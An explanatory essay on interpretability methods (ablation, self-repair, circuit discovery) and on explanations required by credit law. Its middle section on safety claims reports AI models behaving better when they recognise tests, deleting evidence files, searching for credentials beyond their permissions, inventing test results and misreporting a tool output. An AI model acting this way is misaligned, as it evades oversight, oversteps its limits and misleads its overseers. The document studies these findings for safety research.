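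Drop-and-refit importance gave near-duplicate features low scores in the same way. But in the loan example, ablating income made the linear model's predictions much worse, because the model could not switch to neighbourhood income without retraining. A network with a backup component can switch to it within a single run, because later components respond to the outputs of earlier ones. Ablating a component can therefore understate its importance, just as dropping an input and retraining does for the input.

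If the backup restored only 70% of the loss, ablating the primary would lower the margin by 0.6, slightly more than the 0.5 for the third head. The Shapley values would be 1.3 for the primary, 0.7 for the backup and 0.5 for the third head.

### Self-repair in real models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) scored every layer of a seven-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, once by its direct effect on the answer and once by ablation, which means removing the layer and measuring the damage. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggested, even though it can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more, and some MLP blocks that normally push the answer's logit down did so less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the loss.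 The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing this kind of compensation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the finding to single attention heads and ordinary text. It measures self-repair as the gap between the expected and actual drop in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. On average, self-repair made up for only part of the head's contribution, but it varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded that contribution.

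Part of the compensation for a removed head, possibly 30%, came from normalization rather than backup by other components. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. For one head in the last attention layer of a small model, zero ablation could raise the right token's logit although the head had been contributing to it.

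The name circuit in GPT-2 small contains the best-documented backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the circuit's three primary heads lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When the primary heads were removed but the backups were held at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' extra activity does support the answer.

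Gong and colleagues prove that scores taken one component at a time from the intact network cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In the example above, the backup and a fourth head that never did anything would both score 0 in the first two rows. Their method instead measures how much a component's ablation effect grows once the primary heads are gone:

Growth(c) = effect of ablating c without the primary heads − effect of ablating c in the intact network

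Ranking heads by growth placed a known backup head in GPT-2 small above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered that figure to 40%, so the result did not just reflect damage in general. But an analyst must already know which heads are primary, and the evidence from other circuits is weaker. Growth agreed with a direct test of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

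Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that denoising ranks one primary head in this circuit first among all 144 heads, with a score of 2.58, while noising ranks it twelfth, with a score of 0.29. This is much as one would expect if other heads can compensate for it. Yet three of the four backups that most resemble the primary heads had about the same effect whether or not the primary heads were present. Other backups had larger effects when the primary heads were absent, with one rising from 0.05 to 0.31. Gong and colleagues define their score by setting heads to zero, while this study inserted outputs from corrupted sentences, which may be why the backups looked less uniform here.

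Denoising also misses most of the nine heads that help the network by detecting that a name occurs twice. No name is repeated in the corrupted sentences, so restoring one of these heads by itself has almost no effect. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them there.

Joint ablation does not settle the matter either. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the margin when the circuit is intact, but they push the output towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated, so ablating them as well raises the margin by 1.08.

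### Two scoring methods, two circuits

Li and Subramani tested how much circuits depend on the scoring method in five newer models with two to four billion parameters each. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the name task, questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component with EAP-IG and with RelP and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the components that were in the top 10% in at least half of the examples.

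The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where overlap is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, so the choice of method seemed to matter more than the choice of task.

That comparison depends heavily on the two Gemma models. EAP-IG's circuits there have about 23 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and each model has only 26 such blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks out of 26 must share at least 20, an overlap of 0.77. In the Llama and Qwen models, the paper's component counts imply an average overlap between tasks of roughly 0.35 to 0.43. In the Llama models, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlap by 0.15 to 0.45, so changing the method alters the circuit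 about as much as changing the task. This is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to identify the components behind a behaviour.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the methods estimate different effects. Li and Subramani set up RelP to approximate denoising, while EAP-IG averages slopes along the whole path between the two inputs. Noising and denoising can diverge widely, so even exact versions of the two scores might rank components differently.

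The paper is mainly about two other properties of circuits, consistency and specificity. Consistency is the share of each example's top components that belong to the task's circuit. Specificity is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses when the researchers ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's. They computed both for whole components and for single neurons, and repeated the specificity test with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary replacement value.

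| Units and method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The components selected for a task are much the same from one example to the next, but ablating them damages other tasks about as much as the task itself. The neurons selected for a task vary more between examples, but ablating them damages that task more than others. In one of the Llama models, 17 components belonged to EAP-IG's circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general-purpose work that every task needs. At this circuit size, EAP-IG selects most of a model's MLP blocks whatever the task, and a model without them probably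 can't do any task well. The lack of specificity may therefore be due as much to the size of the circuits as to how the network divides its work.

The researchers also compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of component types. Ablating EAP-IG's component circuits reduced accuracy more than ablating the random sets did, by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 11% for RelP's. The comparison is less reliable for EAP-IG in the Gemma models, because a circuit with 23 of the 26 MLP blocks leaves too few other blocks to form a matching random set.

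Mean ablation gave very similar results. Accuracy losses under the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for components and at least 0.80 for neurons. This check changed only how the researchers tested the circuits, not how they found them, so it does not help to choose between EAP-IG and RelP.

Scoring finer units does not necessarily solve the problem. Li and Subramani repeated the EAP-IG tests on Gemma 2 2B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the residual stream into many rarely active parts. These features were as specific as neurons and only somewhat more consistent, at 17% against 9%. On the name task, ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the sentences left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each sentence's own top features instead cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. The researchers conclude that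 the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that determine the name vary from sentence to sentence. A circuit built from the components most examples share can therefore miss the ones that determine the answer in each example.

### Is the circuit faithful, and would it be found again?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything outside it. The original study of the name circuit reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the margin. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating connections between components gave higher scores than ablating whole components. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used exactly the same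 method.

The score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has margins of 4 and 0.1 on two sentences, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 0.3. Averaging the margins first gives 1.65/2.05, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. In the real data, a few sentences had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

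A good score on the intact model is also weak evidence of how a circuit behaves under intervention. Gong and colleagues compared the drop in margin when the primary heads are removed from the full model with the drop when they are removed from a circuit. For a circuit without the backups, the two drops differed by 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the highest growth reduced the gap to 0.24. Eight heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18. But knocking out those heads changed the model's output quite differently from knocking out the documented backups, so the set that gives the smallest gap is not necessarily the right one.

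Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether a second study would find the same circuit. They reran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three tasks and three models. The circuits, here sets of connections, had an average overlap of 0.56 with each other. Paraphrasing the prompts changed them less, with an overlap of 0.80. Part of the variation is real, since even with exact patching, a connection's score typically varied between inputs by about half its average. With attribution patching, the variation often exceeded the average.

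Changing the method's settings could matter even more. On a task that requires predicting a year later than the one in the prompt, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 connections in a Llama model. Each circuit's answers differed from the full model's in about 20% of cases, so the two were equally faithful by that test, yet they shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086). Because both circuits came from the same model, this is disagreement between equally good explanations rather than between equally accurate models. The paper's low overlaps on the name task are less informative, because those circuits had at most 12 connections and their answers differed from the full model's at least 69% of the time.

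Méloux and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of variation in the circuits found. The estimates may be unstable because the dataset is small or the approximation is crude, which more data or exact patching could fix. Alternatively, the circuit may be non-identifiable, meaning that several different circuits satisfy the criteria equally well regardless of the amount of data. Their experiments measure instability and cannot prove non-identifiability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

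Some of the instability seems avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, a scoring method whose circuits were at least as stable under resampling as those of EAP-IG and about as faithful. The paper also finds that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so it searches for a circuit separately for each template. A dataset that mixes templates may yield a blend of several circuits that can change with the mix of templates.

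## Safety claims that rest on internal components

Developers of large language models now cite tests on internal components as evidence about whether a model is safe. They publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. One reason to examine a model's internals is that it may recognise a safety test and behave better than it would in real use, and its output may not show this.

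Outside testers ran into the problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic's system card reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models. Yet when asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. Another tester, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often in its trials.

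### Suppressing the signs of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to find out how the model would behave if it did not recognise that it was being tested. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, whose features are patterns inside the network rather than inputs such as income or age. On scenarios that tempt the model into misconduct, several features for fake or fictional content were more active in the finished model than in an early training snapshot.

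The researchers assembled 14 directions in the network's activity that might represent being tested. Ten were internal features, including the ones that had grown. They made the other four by subtracting the activity on one prompt from the activity on another, for example "real scenario" from "fictional scenario". They then suppressed each direction by steering, which differs from ablation:

Ablation: h → h − (h·v)v

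Steering: h → h − αv

Here h is the residual stream at one token, v is the unit-length direction, h·v is how active the direction is, and α is a strength that the researcher chooses. Suppose the direction has activity 3 on a test and 0 on an ordinary request. Ablation sets both to 0. Steering with a strength of 5 gives −2 and −5, so it changes the network even where the direction was inactive, and it can produce internal states that no real input would. Shuffled features cause the same extrapolation problem.

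| Scenarios | Mentions a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

In one of the honeypots, the model played an assistant that had shared company secrets and got a chance to delete the evidence. It normally refused, but with one of the testing directions suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

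Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests. It also concluded that the model is "genuinely fairly aligned", because even when steering suppressed this recognition, it misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Sonnet 4.5, since Sonnet 4 kept whatever awareness of testing it had. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same steering and sometimes behaved worse than Sonnet 4.

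### What the random directions rule out

Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so as a control, the researchers steered along ten random internal features at the same strength. Mentions of testing fell less than with the chosen directions, and the model took no misaligned actions.

The honeypot result is hard to explain by chance. All eight misaligned actions occurred in the 100 prompts with steering, and none in the 100 without it. If steering made no difference, a split like that would happen only about one time in 300. The researchers tried 14 directions, which makes one extreme result more likely, but none of the ten random directions produced a misaligned action. The sabotage result is much weaker. Steering led to three misaligned actions in 50 prompts, compared with none without steering, and a difference like that would happen by chance about one time in eight.

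The control is incomplete because the random features matched the strength of the other internal features but not that of the four directions made from prompts. The researchers also tuned the steering strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without garbling the output. In a later card, for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic built its random directions from pairs of unrelated sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. These match directions made from prompts more closely.

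Random directions also cannot show that the chosen direction matches its label. The internal feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" makes words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. Many of the scenarios are about fraud, so suppressing this feature might make the model worse at detecting wrongdoing, whether or not it treats the scenario as a test. The researchers consider this unlikely but cannot rule it out. In one transcript that is evidence against it, the model with the feature suppressed trained on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that it was violating the policy, so it had evidently processed the rule. In the deleted-files case, however, the model did not discuss the deletion, and the researchers accept that steering may have impaired its reasoning.

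### When suppression changes nothing

Steering had no effect on misconduct in the financial crimes scenarios. This does not show that the model made no use of the suppressed directions. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever either of two internal signals is on, one for tests and one for wrongdoing:

| Signals on | Normally | Test signal suppressed | Wrongdoing signal suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
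| both | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| test only | refuses | complies | refuses |

In the first row, suppressing either signal alone makes no difference, although the model uses both. Each signal would get an ablation score of zero, as the primary and backup heads did in the previous section.

For a safety claim, though, the first row is reassuring, because the model would still refuse if it believed the scenario was real. The auditor only has to show that the model still refuses without the test signal, not that the signal is unused.

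That argument holds only if the suppression is complete, which is hard to establish. Other components may carry the same information, and a drop in how often the model mentions being tested is only indirect evidence that it is less aware of the test. Anthropic suggests that some of the directions may affect whether the model talks about tests, while others may affect whether it recognises them. In the financial crimes scenarios, the unsteered model mentioned testing only 10% of the time, yet it never misbehaved.

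The effect of suppressing internal components can also depend on the kind of misconduct. In an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed three directions linked to recognising a test, sensitivity to being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. In automated audits, in which one model tests another in many simulated situations, average scores for misaligned behaviour rose moderately but stayed below those of two earlier models without steering. Most of the increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The claim that the model behaves well because it knows it is being tested may therefore be partly true for misuse but largely false for deception, at least for these directions and scenarios.

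Developers can also test the effect of awareness by changing the prompt, which avoids unnatural internal states. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI in safety evaluations and in similar real situations. All six made the right decision less often in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing substantially raised its success rate if the stated aim was correct and substantially lowered it if the aim was wrong. A direction that represents "this is a test" may therefore miss the part of awareness that matters, the model's guess about what the test is for.

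Other models may react differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one tempting task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative. Outsiders can easily repeat prompt changes, but these changes cannot remove a model's existing suspicion that it is being tested.

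### Labels and causes

The Mythos Preview card describes an internal feature whose effect does not follow from its label. The model had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials, so it searched for them in places it should not have. The feature, labelled "unsafe and risky code", was active during the search. When Anthropic suppressed the feature, the model searched less and did the task by ordinary means.

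Amplifying the feature also reduced the search, because the model began to refuse and to describe the task as unsafe. An analyst who had not tested this would conclude that the feature promotes the search and that amplifying it would make matters worse. In some other situations, moderate amplification increased the bad action and stronger amplification reduced it. The researchers think that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, and that the second has more influence at high strength. A single importance score cannot describe this effect, because even the direction of the effect depends on how much the feature is changed.

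Evidence from steering is more convincing when it agrees with what happens in ordinary use. The same researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked, and reran them from just before the destructive action. Steering towards calm, positive emotions led to less deliberation and more destructive actions, while steering towards negative emotions or a cautious personality had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, the researchers also found that positive emotion directions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought. This agreement makes it less likely that the effect is an artefact of steering.

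They had less success explaining what training had changed. The effects of individual internal features often changed during training, and the features whose activity grew or shrank were not clearly the ones with the corresponding effects on behaviour. This weakens an inference in the Sonnet 4.5 card. The "fake or suspicious content" feature became more active during training, and suppressing it increased misconduct, so Anthropic inferred that its growth was probably part of the reason misconduct had fallen. Both observations can be correct and the inference still wrong if the feature did something different in the earlier snapshot.

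A feature can also be active during a suspicious act without having caused it. In one test of Opus 4.6, a software tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Internal features for deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had meant to mislead. The researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that contributed to the answer, and found that the network had already worked out 491 while reading the question and that this result had outweighed the tool's.

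The deception features became active after the model had written the wrong report. A transformer processes text from left to right, so this later activity cannot have caused the error. The researchers concluded that the model had not inserted the number to deceive, but that it afterwards represented its own report as misleading. A reader who saw only a list of active features would probably have thought the model had lied.

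### Reading internal states in words

More recent cards rely heavily on tools that translate a network's activity into sentences. One such tool, which Anthropic calls an activation verbalizer, is a language model trained to describe the content of the activity at a single token. In the Mythos Preview audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, the figure was about 0.3%. This difference suggests that the verbalizer is detecting something about the audits, although the company notes that false alarms might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

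About 29% of individual audit conversations showed some unspoken awareness, but the figure rises to more than half when counting complete investigations. It also depends on the tool used. The researchers built a second tool, a probe, from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a test, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. They treated a transcript as a firm example when both tools flagged it, which is sensible for finding examples but leaves the overall rate uncertain.

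Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows what these tools can add to reading the output. In a coding session with no means of running code, an early snapshot wrote two versions of a game's computer opponent and reported that one "wins decisively" in test runs that never happened. The readout at those words described the model as inventing the experiment. The transcript was enough to show that the result was false, but the readout suggests that the model was not merely confused.

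The verbalizer's output does not prove that the network represented its claim about the test as false. The verbalizer is itself a language model, and Anthropic warns that such tools can make up details. The activity it reads contains much information about the conversation, so it might infer that no test took place even if the network did not represent the claim as false. The findings also came mostly from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how often the network makes such false claims. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment problem.

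Calling an internal state "awareness" can also claim too much. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 states that the model sometimes takes destructive actions and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". Anthropic treats this as a finding about the model's state of mind. But in one Mythos Preview session, internal features for breaking policy were active while the model planned its way around a block, and the verbalizer's output described the plan as legitimate. The researchers interpreted the features as representing that the model was getting around a check, not that it considered this wrong, and the two readings would call for different remedies.

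The latest scores are also used to attribute choices to these internal states. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. A judge model assigns the scores after an investigator reviews the transcript with interpretability tools. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect of awareness on behaviour. This is fair, because reading a transcript, even with good tools, cannot show what the model would have done without the awareness. In June, Anthropic had described the effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour as "only modest".

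### Should a safety case depend on internals?

The argument for looking inside a model is that a capable, deceptive one could tell its testers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the wider case for interpretability in a 2025 essay. He argued that developers can currently find "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. Seeing inside the model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge it has.

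Neel Nanda (2025) replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that this argument holds tests of behaviour to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. Nanda runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and once held the view that the essay criticises. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, which makes the concepts hard to separate, and the available tools introduce errors. A summary of Nanda's argument adds that there is no ground truth against which to check an explanation. Showing that a network is not deceptive is harder still, because a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows how much of a network one must understand before the search counts as complete. Nanda does not expect either approach to give highly reliable safeguards (perhaps a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe) for systems far more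 capable than people.

One reply to Nanda's essay suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid the problem of absence by running only the part they understood. Another commenter answered that, as far as they knew, no existing explanation accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that it addressed. The proposal would also need a stricter standard of understanding than researchers now use, since a component with a plausible label can also carry information the label doesn't describe.

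In a different reply, one participant argued that a commercial model's internals might be more trustworthy than its text. Methods that use only a model's text had looked powerful in some research, including a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues of a model trained with a hidden objective, but companies train their products much harder to sound friendly than those researchers trained their test models. The argument is plausible, although nobody in the discussion offered a measurement.

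A researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI systems agreed with most of the essay and raised a problem for audits. Even if internal evidence revealed a deceptive model, it might not convince anyone else. A recording of a model deleting files is easy to understand, but an active feature labelled "deception" needs an expert to interpret it, and the Opus 4.6 case shows that the obvious interpretation can be wrong. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier critique, goes further and argues that most proposed uses of interpretability would probably work better without it.

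Nanda wants interpretability to be one of several defences, because it may catch what other methods miss. How much it adds depends on whether the methods fail on the same models. If behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models, internal tests miss 30%, and the failures are independent, only 3% go undetected. But if the internal tests miss every model that the behavioural tests miss, they add nothing and 10% still go undetected.

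When a developer uses its own models as investigators, verbalizers and judges, those models may share the same failures. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this criticism of an earlier 2026 card. The card's evaluators came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The paper argues that some of the card's verdicts are overconfident, but it does not call Opus 4.8 unsafe.

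By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet as a model for more practical work, because a simple method worked better there than complicated ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda also described becoming "a big convert to probes", which are simple detectors trained on a network's activity. Researchers can at least check a probe's error rate on cases where they know the answer, but they have no such cases for deception by a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving.

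## What laws on automated decisions ask for, and whether importance scores supply it

Some laws on automated decisions entitle a refused applicant to reasons, and some entitle the applicant to an account of how the company used their data. Others set rules for how companies document or check their models. A feature ranking can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

### Reasons for a refused loan

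In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and stating that the applicant fell short of a passing score isn't enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The reasons explain one decision by one model. The lender does not have to rank them or explain what change would have led to approval.

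The commentary lets the lender choose the method and describes two acceptable ones. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, taken over either all applicants or those who only just passed, and pick the factors with the largest shortfalls. In a scoring system that adds up points, the shortfall from the average of all applicants is the marginal SHAP value with its sign reversed. American regulators thus accepted this kind of importance score long before SHAP existed.

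The two methods can point to different main reasons. The earlier loan model adds income to 0.6 times years in the job. Suppose that a strict lender sets the pass mark at 1.36, which about one applicant in eight reaches. Applicants who only just pass have, on average, 1.00 point for income and 0.36 for years in the job. A refused applicant has an income 0.3 standard deviations below average and has spent one standard deviation less time than average in the job:

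| Compared with | Shortfall in income | Shortfall in years in job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Applicants who just passed | 1.30 | 0.96 |

Years in the job is the main reason in one comparison and income in the other, although the model and the applicant are the same. A notice that listed both reasons would hide this difference. The choice of comparison matters more when a model has dozens of features and only four fit on the notice.

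The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a company that refuses someone on the basis of a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, ranked by their effect on it. The Act's rules on refusal notices apply to anyone who uses a credit report against a person, including employers, landlords and insurers (Federal Register, 2024).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used to publish its interpretation of these duties for machine learning. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It added that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check them. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) concerned the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample notice. It said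 that lenders using AI may not tick the nearest item if it fails to describe the real reason.

The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars. It withdrew the one on complex algorithms on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Lenders still have a statutory duty to give specific reasons, but they have lost an official interpretation of how that duty applies to AI.

### Income or debt?

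Caraker and colleagues describe how retraining a model could change the reason given in a credit refusal notice. A credit model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which have a correlation of about 0.85. When the lender trains the model with one random seed, SHAP ranks income first, and the refused applicant reads that their income is insufficient. With another seed, it ranks the ratio first, and the same applicant reads that their debts are too high for their income.

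The example is hypothetical, and the paper's experiments gave very different rates for such swaps. In synthetic credit data where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, they changed places only 8% of the time. In another test, 20% of the reasons changed between models at a correlation of 0.3, none at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% at 0.9. The highest rate came from a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with 25 XGBoost models and five income features, such as salary and bonus, at a correlation of 0.7. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% got a different main reason depending on the model.

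That figure probably overstates the problem for real notices. It seems to count an applicant if even one of the 25 models disagrees with the rest. If each model had a 2.2% chance of disagreeing, about 43% of applicants would be counted. Also, the most common swap was between salary and bonus, and a notice that gave "insufficient income" as the reason would cover both.

A notice concerns the model that made the decision. If the deployed model relied mainly on income, then income is an accurate reason, even if a retrained model would have relied on debt. Two banks with different models can refuse the same person for different reasons without either notice being false. The randomness that leads Caraker and colleagues to call the notice a coin flip occurs when the lender trains the model, before the person applies.

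Their proposal to average the SHAP values of 25 retrained models and report income and the debt ratio as joint reasons could even make a notice less accurate. The earlier income model and neighbourhood model gave one applicant the same score for different reasons. Averaging their SHAP values gives −0.65 for income, −0.35 for the neighbourhood and −0.6 for years in the job. A bank that had deployed the income model might then list the neighbourhood as a reason, which the commentary to Regulation B prohibits because the bank's model never scored it.

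Instability does weaken broader claims. A bank can't cite one model's ranking as evidence that its lending generally depends more on income than on debt, because the next version may reverse the order. The notice also becomes a poor guide for the applicant, who may pay off debts and reapply after the bank has switched to a retrained model that relies on income. Higher earnings would help with both reasons, because they also lower the ratio of debt payments to income. If someone pays $20,000 a year on their debts, a rise in income from $40,000 to $50,000 cuts that ratio from 50% to 40%.

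### When is an audit a coin flip?

The same paper extends the argument to audits for discrimination by proxy, where a feature such as postcode stands in for race. Its theorem compares the proxy with an ordinary feature, such as income. It assumes that the two are strongly correlated, that the auditor examines a single trained model, and that their average importance is similar:

|μj − μk| < zα σ / √M

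Here μj and μk are the two features' average scores over retrained models, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores, zα is a significance threshold, commonly 1.96, and M is the number of models, here 1. By the theorem, the audit flags the proxy, meaning it ranks the proxy above the other feature, with probability 1/2, give or take a small error. Two audits of separately trained models would then contradict each other about half the time.

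These conditions are too weak to support that conclusion. With one model, they allow the gap between the features to be almost 1.96 standard deviations. The paper's own formula for ranking reversals, Φ(−Δ/σ), gives:

| Gap, in standard deviations | Less important feature ranks higher | Two audits disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 5% |

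The audit is a coin flip only if the two features are almost equally important. The theorem's error term allows for scores that don't follow the bell curve, but not for a difference in importance between the features. The paper also calculates that an audit of three proxies would get all three right only one time in eight, which would require three such near-ties with independent outcomes.

Even an exact tie between two features' scores need not invalidate an audit of a deployed model. Two auditors who apply the same method to the same model should get the same ranking, apart from any sampling error. The order also does not determine whether the model relies on a proxy such as postcode. If postcode and income have high, nearly equal scores, postcode matters a great deal whether it ranks first or second. Tests that measure discrimination directly do not need the ranking.

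The theorem is more relevant to auditors who cannot inspect the original model and have to train their own copy. It also applies to a bank that audits one version of a model and relies on the result for later, retrained versions.

### What bank supervisors expect

American bank supervisors look at how a lender builds and checks its models, so differences between retrained versions matter more to them. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

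Under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank validates a model by examining its design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it in use. The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" once, along with benchmarking against other models, as an option when reviewing the theory behind a model is less practical. It does not require feature rankings, reasons for individual decisions or counterfactuals. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices.

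*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also rescinds 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine learning but not generative or agentic AI, and the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use those.

Five weeks after the change, Caraker and colleagues still recommended averaged rankings for compliance with SR 11-7. The new guidance does not require their method, but the method fits it well. The guidance encourages banks to identify and communicate a model's limitations, and if the top features change when a bank retrains its model several times, that is a limitation of the bank's explanations.

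### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Only a recital, which is not binding, mentions an explanation of a particular decision, so lawyers argued for years over whether people had a right to one. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes rulings in Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only the weights of the factors across all cases. Such weights are a form of global importance, which may not show what decided a particular case. For example, income could have half the total weight even if credit history decided the case in question.

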